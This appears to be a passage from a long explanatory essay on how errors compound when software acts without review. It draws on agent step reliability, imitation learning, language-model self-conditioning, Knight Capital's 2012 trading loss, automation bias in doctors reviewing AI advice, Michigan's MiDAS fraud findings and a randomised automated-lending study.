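Errors can also grow when nobody gains from them. A program that acts without review can base each step on a mistake in the previous one, repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, or act so fast that money is lost before anyone notices.

### A hundred steps at 99% reliability

Suppose a software agent closes a company's monthly accounts in 100 steps. It gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error makes the accounts wrong. The chance that the accounts come out right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

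If a check catches nine in ten errors before they take effect, and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The timing of the check matters. A reviewer who saw only the finished accounts, and caught nine bad sets in ten, would let through bad accounts 6% of the time but would have to send the work back 57% of the time. By then the agent may have made payments that nobody can reverse.

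Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this reasoning into a formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693. The reliability that the user demands matters just as much. The agent that can finish 69 steps half the time can finish only 22 steps 80% of the time, and a single step 99% of the time.

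### Why one mistake leads to others

The calculation assumes that step 60 is no harder after an error at step 59. This is often false in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. Once the program drifts towards the verge, it has few examples to go on and is likely to make another mistake.

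*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell on how much errors can accumulate. If the program errs with probability *ε* in the situations the *expert* gets into, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²*ε*, because the first mistake can happen at any step and spoil all the steps that follow.

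Suppose the steering program makes one mistake per 1,000 decisions in the situations a good driver encounters, and a trip takes 100 decisions. If the errors are independent, it makes 0.1 mistakes per trip on average. If its first mistake instead causes it to get every later decision on the trip wrong, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples that average, to about 18.8.

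A model's good record as an adviser is weak evidence that it will perform well when it acts on its own. Suppose a driving program only advises, and its log shows one error in 1,000 suggestions. When it makes a bad suggestion, the driver ignores it and keeps the car in the middle of the road, so the next suggestion again concerns a familiar situation. The error rate is correct, but it was measured while a driver kept errors from affecting later steps, so it is a poor guide to how the program will do when it steers.

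Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data from the situations the program itself reaches. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The program retrains on the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. The expected extra penalty then grows roughly as *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the program's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If recovering from a mistake adds a penalty of 3, and the error rate is still one in 1,000, the expected extra penalty for a 100-decision trip is about 0.3. In Ross and colleagues' tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

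The linear growth depends on *u* being small, meaning the expert can recover from the program's mistakes. If the car has gone over a cliff, no driver can demonstrate how to recover, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert at will. Whether an action is reversible therefore affects how fast errors grow, as well as how much harm each one does.

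Errors can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which a small error can grow by about 6% with every step until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that rate would multiply the error by more than 400. Robot designers often have the robot carry out several actions each time it observes its surroundings. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. But the robot then can't react to anything that happens between observations.

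### Do language models learn from their own mistakes, or repeat them?

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether language models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. They designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total.

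Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula above, an agent with about 95.5% reliability per step would have roughly a 50% chance. First-turn accuracy was a poor guide to performance over the whole task because accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

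Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes led them to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

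This probably happens because these models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards reasoning models for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern, and because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers at once and Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432, while large models without reasoning managed six at most. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

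Simpler fixes had mixed success. Removing older turns from the conversation helped, but only because keeping a running total requires nothing except the latest figure. Asking models to check their previous answer helped some of them in early turns, until the extra text filled their context window. The reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of agents that were more realistic than adding numbers, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They warn that such judgments are subjective.

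### Evidence of recovery

A model that is unaffected by its past mistakes may not repair them. In Sinha and colleagues' main measure, one wrong total counts as failure even if the model later corrects it, so their results are mostly about how errors accumulate. DAgger is much better evidence of recovery, because the program learns what to do after an error.

Measurements of whole tasks also provide indirect evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about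 an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

An agent that makes ten mistakes and fixes them all counts as successful here. If a 27-hour task took 2,700 actions and no error could be repaired, an agent that succeeded half the time could make only about one error in 3,900 actions. Agents probably err more often than that and recover, for example by running a program they wrote, seeing it crash and fixing it.

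A company deciding whether to let an agent act alone should be careful with the 27-hour horizon, because it assumes a 50% failure rate, which few companies would accept. If unrepaired errors occur at a constant rate, the horizon falls to just under 9 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%. This conversion is rough, because the error rate is unlikely to be constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder.

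The human times behind the measure are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if the estimates of human time were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

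AI agents seem to do less well on work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because the 26.7 hours comes from a different capability index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but these problems probably don't explain the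 whole gap.

Part of the explanation may be that agents recover best when something outside them reveals the error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. It also finds that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it, including the parts that retry failed steps. Outside evidence is scarce on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A badly designed evaluation can still run without errors, so the agent gets no signal to try again, as it would from a failed test.

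### The same mistake in a thousand cases

Errors can also accumulate when every decision takes a single step. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a month and gets 2% of them wrong. The average is 20 errors a month whoever decides, but the variance of that number is

*nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of cases, *q* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two cases. If loan officers make unrelated mistakes, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so a month with more than 35 errors would be very rare. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is 44. At a correlation of 1 it is 140, because in 49 months out of 50 nothing goes wrong, and in the other month all 1,000 decisions are wrong.

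A lender that looked only at average accuracy could not tell these situations apart. Real models fall between the extremes, since a fault usually affects one type of applicant. Human officers do too, because they share training, guidelines and prejudices, so their mistakes only partly cancel. A single model is easier to correct once somebody finds the fault, because one correction fixes it everywhere, whereas a bank would have to retrain 100 officers one by one.

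Errors can also be correlated across institutions. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only one good borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five refuse one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models built from the same training data also tend to fail the same people, so lenders that build separate models from the same credit records would still share many mistakes.

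Sharing a model can also hurt the institutions that use it, even if the model is better than what each used before, as Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In a small example, two employers each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. The shared model ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The first employer hires the top-ranked candidate and the second hires the next in the ranking, so one of them gets the good candidate 80% of the time.

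Now suppose each employer makes its own ranking, which puts the good candidate first only 55% of the time and otherwise second or third with equal probability. If the first employer misses the good candidate, the second has a 66% chance of preferring that candidate to the remaining rival. Together they hire the good candidate 85% of the time. The less accurate employers do better because the second can hire the good candidate when the first does not.

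### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Errors in the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital, a US trading firm, more than $460 million. The fault was in the firm's router rather than in a forecast. The router was a program that split up customers' orders and sent the parts to the market.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), Knight moved a section of the router's code in 2005. The change broke an old function that the firm no longer meant to use but had left in place. When Knight updated the router in late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked (Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

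When the market opened, orders reaching that server triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars in positions it didn't want. On average, the router sent about 1,500 orders and the firm lost about $170,000 every second. At that rate, a ten-minute delay in finding the fault would cost about $100 million.

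Knight lacked several simple checks. It had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although the router was sending about 19,000 for each one it received. The account that received the shares was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's overall financial exposure. Knight also lacked adequate procedures for testing new code and for telling staff what to do in an emergency. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

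The SEC charged Knight in its first enforcement action under its 2010 market access rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires firms that trade directly on an exchange, or give others direct access to one, to maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the controls must deal with erroneous and duplicate orders, and with orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits.

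Such limits can act as fast as the program they restrain, and they work without a diagnosis of the fault. A cap on total exposure would have stopped the router whether the cause was old code, a bad forecast or a typing error. But the rule alone was clearly not enough, because it was already in force in August 2012. The SEC found that Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and had paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

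### What changes when people stay in the chain?

Requiring a person to approve each of Knight's orders would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if that person had approved everything without reading it. At one approval every five seconds, 540 orders would have gone out in 45 minutes instead of 4 million. Damage caused by speed alone is therefore a clear case of a failure that appears only when no person is left between steps. For this safeguard to work, though, the process has to wait for the person's approval. The staff who received the 97 emails could in principle have intervened, but the router sent orders without waiting for them to respond.

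A person between steps can stop an error from carrying forward, but only if they notice it. They can also return the process to a familiar situation, as the driver does by ignoring a bad suggestion. Approving all 100 steps of the monthly accounts would take much of the time the agent was meant to save, so it makes sense to require approval just before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

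People can also pass an error along. Suppose an online estimate of a house's value is 10% too high. The seller uses it to set the asking price, the buyer's agent uses it to justify an offer, and the bank uses it to approve the mortgage. If each independently missed half of such errors, one in eight would get past all three. But if all three rely only on the same estimate, any error the seller misses also gets past the other two, so half of the errors get through.

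The bank may even feel safer than if it had valued the house alone, because the seller, the agent and the website all agree. A surveyor who values the house before seeing their figures would give the bank a second opinion.

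## When does a human reader make a prediction safer?

Whether a human reader makes a prediction safer depends on how many errors they fix and how many they introduce. A surveyor who checks an online valuation can correct a bad figure but can also replace a good one with a worse one. The same is true of a loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations, or a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis.

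### Errors fixed and errors introduced

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reader checks every case, corrects 40% of the model's errors and overrides 4% of its correct recommendations. This fixes 20 of the 50 errors but adds 38 new ones among the 950 cases the model got right. That leaves 68 errors, so the review raises the error rate from 5% to 6.8%.

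In general, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reader catches, and *h* the share of its correct outputs that the reader wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*c* / *h* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

When the model is wrong 5% of the time, the reader has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The reader in the example is only 10 times as likely. The requirement gets harder to meet as the model improves:

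| Model's error rate | Ratio *c*/*h* must exceed | If the reader catches 40% of errors, *h* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

If the model's error rate fell to 1% and the reader's habits stayed the same, the final error rate would be 4.6%, and the reader would have introduced most of those errors. In practice, the reader would probably catch a smaller share of the model's errors, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, and a reader who sees one in every 100 cases gets little practice at spotting them.

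For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An institution can apply this equivalent test to its own records. In the example, 20 of 58 overrides (34%) are right, so review adds errors.

Errors rarely do equal harm, but counting them this way weights them equally. The lender in the earlier examples loses $733 on a default and forgoes $100 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Suppose the 20 errors that officers catch are all loans that would have defaulted, and the 38 they introduce are all refusals of good borrowers. Review then saves $14,660 and costs $3,800, even though it raises the error rate. If lenient officers instead approve 20 good borrowers whom the model would have refused and 38 people who default, the lender gains $2,000 and loses about $27,900. With these values of *e*, *c* and *h*, review is worthwhile if the average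 error caught does more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average error introduced.

The lender could also ask officers to read only the files with the least certain predictions. Suppose they read 100 of the 1,000 files, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The model's error rate there is 30%, so the required ratio is only 2.3. A reader with the same *c* and *h* would fix 12 errors and introduce about 3, so total errors would fall from 50 to about 41. Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, so real readers would probably do somewhat worse.

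### Do people improve on the models they supervise?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

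Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative systems, found the same pattern in 420 newer papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data with only small human checks, but a large mistake is less likely because the results agree with the earlier manual analysis.

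The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy at 73% across different tasks. People classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. With a model error rate of 27%, the ratio *c*/*h* had to exceed 2.7 in both tasks for people to improve on the AI's accuracy. The bird classifiers exceeded that ratio and must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors, but the review readers fell below it. Vaccaro and colleagues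 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Records of overrides suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In a study of ear examinations, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those cases. There were more than two possible diagnoses, so the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong in some of the other 71. If the AI was right in more than 33 of those 71, the rejections did more harm than good.

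### What happens when a doctor gets wrong advice?

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, lowers *c*. Several recent experiments measured this bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In a randomised trial in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

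These results allow a rough estimate of *c* and *h*. If the inserted errors affected only the three altered cases, *c* was about 62%, the share of those cases that doctors got right. *h* was 9.5%, the share of cases they got wrong with error-free advice. Review by such doctors would reduce errors only if the model was wrong in more than about 13% of cases. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of these doctors were not reviewing anything.

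*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a dermatology study, gives all three quantities more directly. In it, 46 doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. The model was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, or 12.5%. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 cases, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that the model got right. That makes *c* 34% and *h* 10%. Their ratio is 3.2, and review needed a ratio above 7 to reduce errors. Doctors were wrong 29.2% of the time alone and 17.4% with the model, while the model alone was wrong 12.5% of the time.

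In 67 cases, the doctors' final answer was wrong and the model's was right. In 61 of these, the doctors had already been wrong before they saw the model's answer and didn't adopt it, so they trusted the model too little as well as too much.

Doctors resisted bad advice less often when a citation seemed to support it. When a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not explain the difference.

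A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have followed it or may have made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated the two explanations in 260 simulated consultations with 13 Spanish doctors. They ran the AI in every consultation but randomized whether the doctor could see its suggestions. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of cases when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't.

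Experience partly protects readers from wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

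Whether readers see the prediction before forming their own judgment also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study of nearly 800 people, published in August 2026. Experienced primary care doctors in the study kept their accuracy even when a dermatology AI gave them bad advice, but doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. An institution can guard against this by having readers record a provisional decision before they see the prediction.

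### When the combination beats both

People improve on a model most when they make different mistakes from it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnosed cases more accurately than individual doctors, individual models, and groups of only doctors or only models. When the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often supplied it.

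When a human reader and a model make different mistakes, combining them improves safety only if someone can tell which answer is right. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain scans, the AI found all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed, and radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. But the AI also raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for radiologists. The AI's 12 extra finds are therefore useful only if a radiologist rechecks its alarms without dismissing the real ones.

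A person can also contribute information that the model lacks, as a loan officer does by telephoning an employer. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with nine general cardiologists and 107 patients' records. Assessments contained clinically significant errors in 13.1% of cases when the cardiologists had help from AMIE, a medical language model, and in 24.3% when they did not. No group in the trial used AMIE alone, so the results don't show whether cardiologists with AMIE did better than AMIE would have done by itself. In one case, AMIE concluded that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong, but it did not have the dates of the tests. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between them.

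Putting the AI's opinion before or after the doctor's does not by itself guarantee an advantage. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both arrangements in a randomised trial. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better relative to the stronger of the two working alone when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar to divide cases instead. The AI would read the scans it is confident about, and doctors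 would read the rest, seeing its advice only when unsure. The proposal follows a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed 78% of them, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The AI's use would be executive for the cases it reads alone, so someone would have to show that its confidence is justified.

### Michigan's fraud findings

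Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud findings entirely by computer and others with some human involvement. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' reports, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, received a default finding of intentional fraud. So did people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they hadn't meant to give false information. They then owed the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and the state could seize their tax refunds and wages.

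The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The same court's 2018 opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, gives a higher reversal rate of more than 93% of 22,427 automatic findings, but it takes its facts from the plaintiffs' complaint. A reversal means the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

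Human involvement probably did not halve the error rate, even though the rate was about half as high in cases referred to investigators. If 100 referred cases had been just like the automatic ones, 85 of the people would not have committed fraud and 15 would have. To bring the reversal rate down to 44%, investigators would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 and none of the 15. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the court's account, in which staff could make findings using the same "logic trees" as the software. The evidence of fraud may simply have been stronger in the referred cases from the start.

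It is also unclear which findings involved a person. According to the court, human involvement can be established only if a staff member edited the file. In the case of plaintiff Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings. But the system's records attributed them to an automatic batch process, which had moved the case through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

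Even so, a 44% reversal rate among cases referred to a person is very high. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of it. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as though they had worked in weeks when they reported no wages. An investigator who applied the same method would repeat the error, so review could catch hardly any of these mistakes. In another 15%, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator with enough time could have done before making the accusation.

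### How advice turns into a decision

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that worked on MiDAS, had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But an examiner who disagreed with a proposal would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Staff have good reasons to agree with a system like this, even though it is formally advisory.

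Fear of blame alone can lead an officer to follow a recommendation that is probably wrong. Suppose an officer gets twice as much blame for wrongly overriding a model as for following a wrong recommendation. An officer who wants to minimise blame will override only if the chance that the model is wrong is above two thirds. To minimise errors, the officer would override whenever that chance is above one half. If wrongly overriding brings four times as much blame, the threshold rises to four fifths.

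A reader who handles many predictions has little time to question each one. Reviewing 1,000 loan applications a month takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each, which is more than one loan officer works in a month. At 90 seconds each, it takes 25 hours. A lender that bought a model to save on staff will be inclined to plan for 90 seconds.

Readers may also lose skill. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study were much easier to mislead, and if a clinic's trainees always read scans with an AI suggestion, the clinic may end up with few readers who can resist a bad one. This is a guess, since the experiments in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues do not establish how working with AI affects skills over time.

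As people stop overriding the model, *c* and *h* fall towards zero and the final error rate approaches the model's own. This is an improvement if their overrides were adding more errors than they removed. But the institution is still paying for review, has lost the overrides that might have revealed the model's mistakes, and may believe it has a safeguard. The same can happen when a user approves every action that an AI agent proposes.

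### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

Governments often permit an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this requirement can do harm. According to Green, the vast majority of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. The requirement then creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for them.

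Michigan's later experience fits this argument. The state outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. After August 2015, the agency kept using MiDAS with staff involved, but according to the plaintiffs' complaint, those staff exercised no more discretion than the software had.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people supply context as well as catch errors, and that context was essential in Michigan. Fraud requires an intention to mislead, and the court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had one. A person therefore had to judge intent, which is a different task from checking the software's answer. The review-error formula doesn't cover this task, because it assumes that the model and the reader are answering the same question.

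Accountability is a weaker reason to involve a person in every case. A named official can explain a decision and answer for it, but an examiner who had to apply the agency's wage-averaging rule was not responsible for the rule. The state was answerable for MiDAS whether or not an examiner had looked at each file. People harmed by the system sued the state, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from it. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement that October, about seven years after the case began.

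A right of appeal also adds human review, but only after the decision and only when someone objects. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard, often after learning facts the agency didn't have. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the figure is weak evidence about the agency's decisions in general, but it does show that a hearing with new evidence can change many outcomes. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but because of faulty notices, many learned of the accusation only after the deadline.

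## What changed in lending when scores began to decide?

Lending offers a fairer comparison of human and software decisions than Michigan does. Michigan's investigators and software handled different cases, so we can't tell from their reversal rates whether the investigators judged better. Automation is also already common in lending. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, lenders used an automated system from one of two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, for about two thirds of new US mortgages in 2023.

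### Two million applications, divided at random

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US car lender that introduced software to do the whole job of its underwriters, the staff who assess applications and set loan terms. Customers apply at a car dealership, the dealer sends each application to several lenders, and the lenders bid for the loan. From 2013, this lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans, with similar numbers from the software and the underwriters.

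| | Human underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Average interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% |

In relative terms, the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. Many borrowers were still repaying when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated some of the profit. But for the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the software's lead in profit was 2.5 percentage points, close to the 2.7 points for all loans.

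The software and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Most of the software's profit lead came from borrowers whose defaults are hard to predict. In a 2021 presentation, Jansen and colleagues put the lead at 4.2 points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. The underwriters did worst relative to the software on the difficult files, which counts against assigning those files to people and routine ones to software.

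The underwriters also had a motive to make risky loans. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low interest rate makes a bid more likely to win. The lender tried to limit its risk by demanding a higher rate from high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters responded by making many risky loans just below 125%, at especially low rates. For those loans, the software's profit lead over the underwriters grew to 7.5 points, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower than theirs.

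The lender's staff were therefore gaming its cut-off, and the software didn't, because it earned no commission. Indarte asks whether difficulty and incentives are separate explanations, since complicated loans may be easier to manipulate. One test would be whether underwriters' complicated loans clustered just below 125% more often than their simpler ones. If they did, the lender might have closed much of the gap by changing how it paid staff.

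### What did the human underwriters see?

The underwriters in the experiment did not see the prediction that the software acted on, so the experiment does not compare advisory with executive use. Jansen and colleagues describe the two processes in their online appendix. The underwriters looked at risk factors such as the applicant's credit score and income, used the lender's guidelines to place the loan in a risk tier, and set an interest rate to suit the tier. The software estimated the risk of default by putting the risk factors into an equation with weights from a regression.

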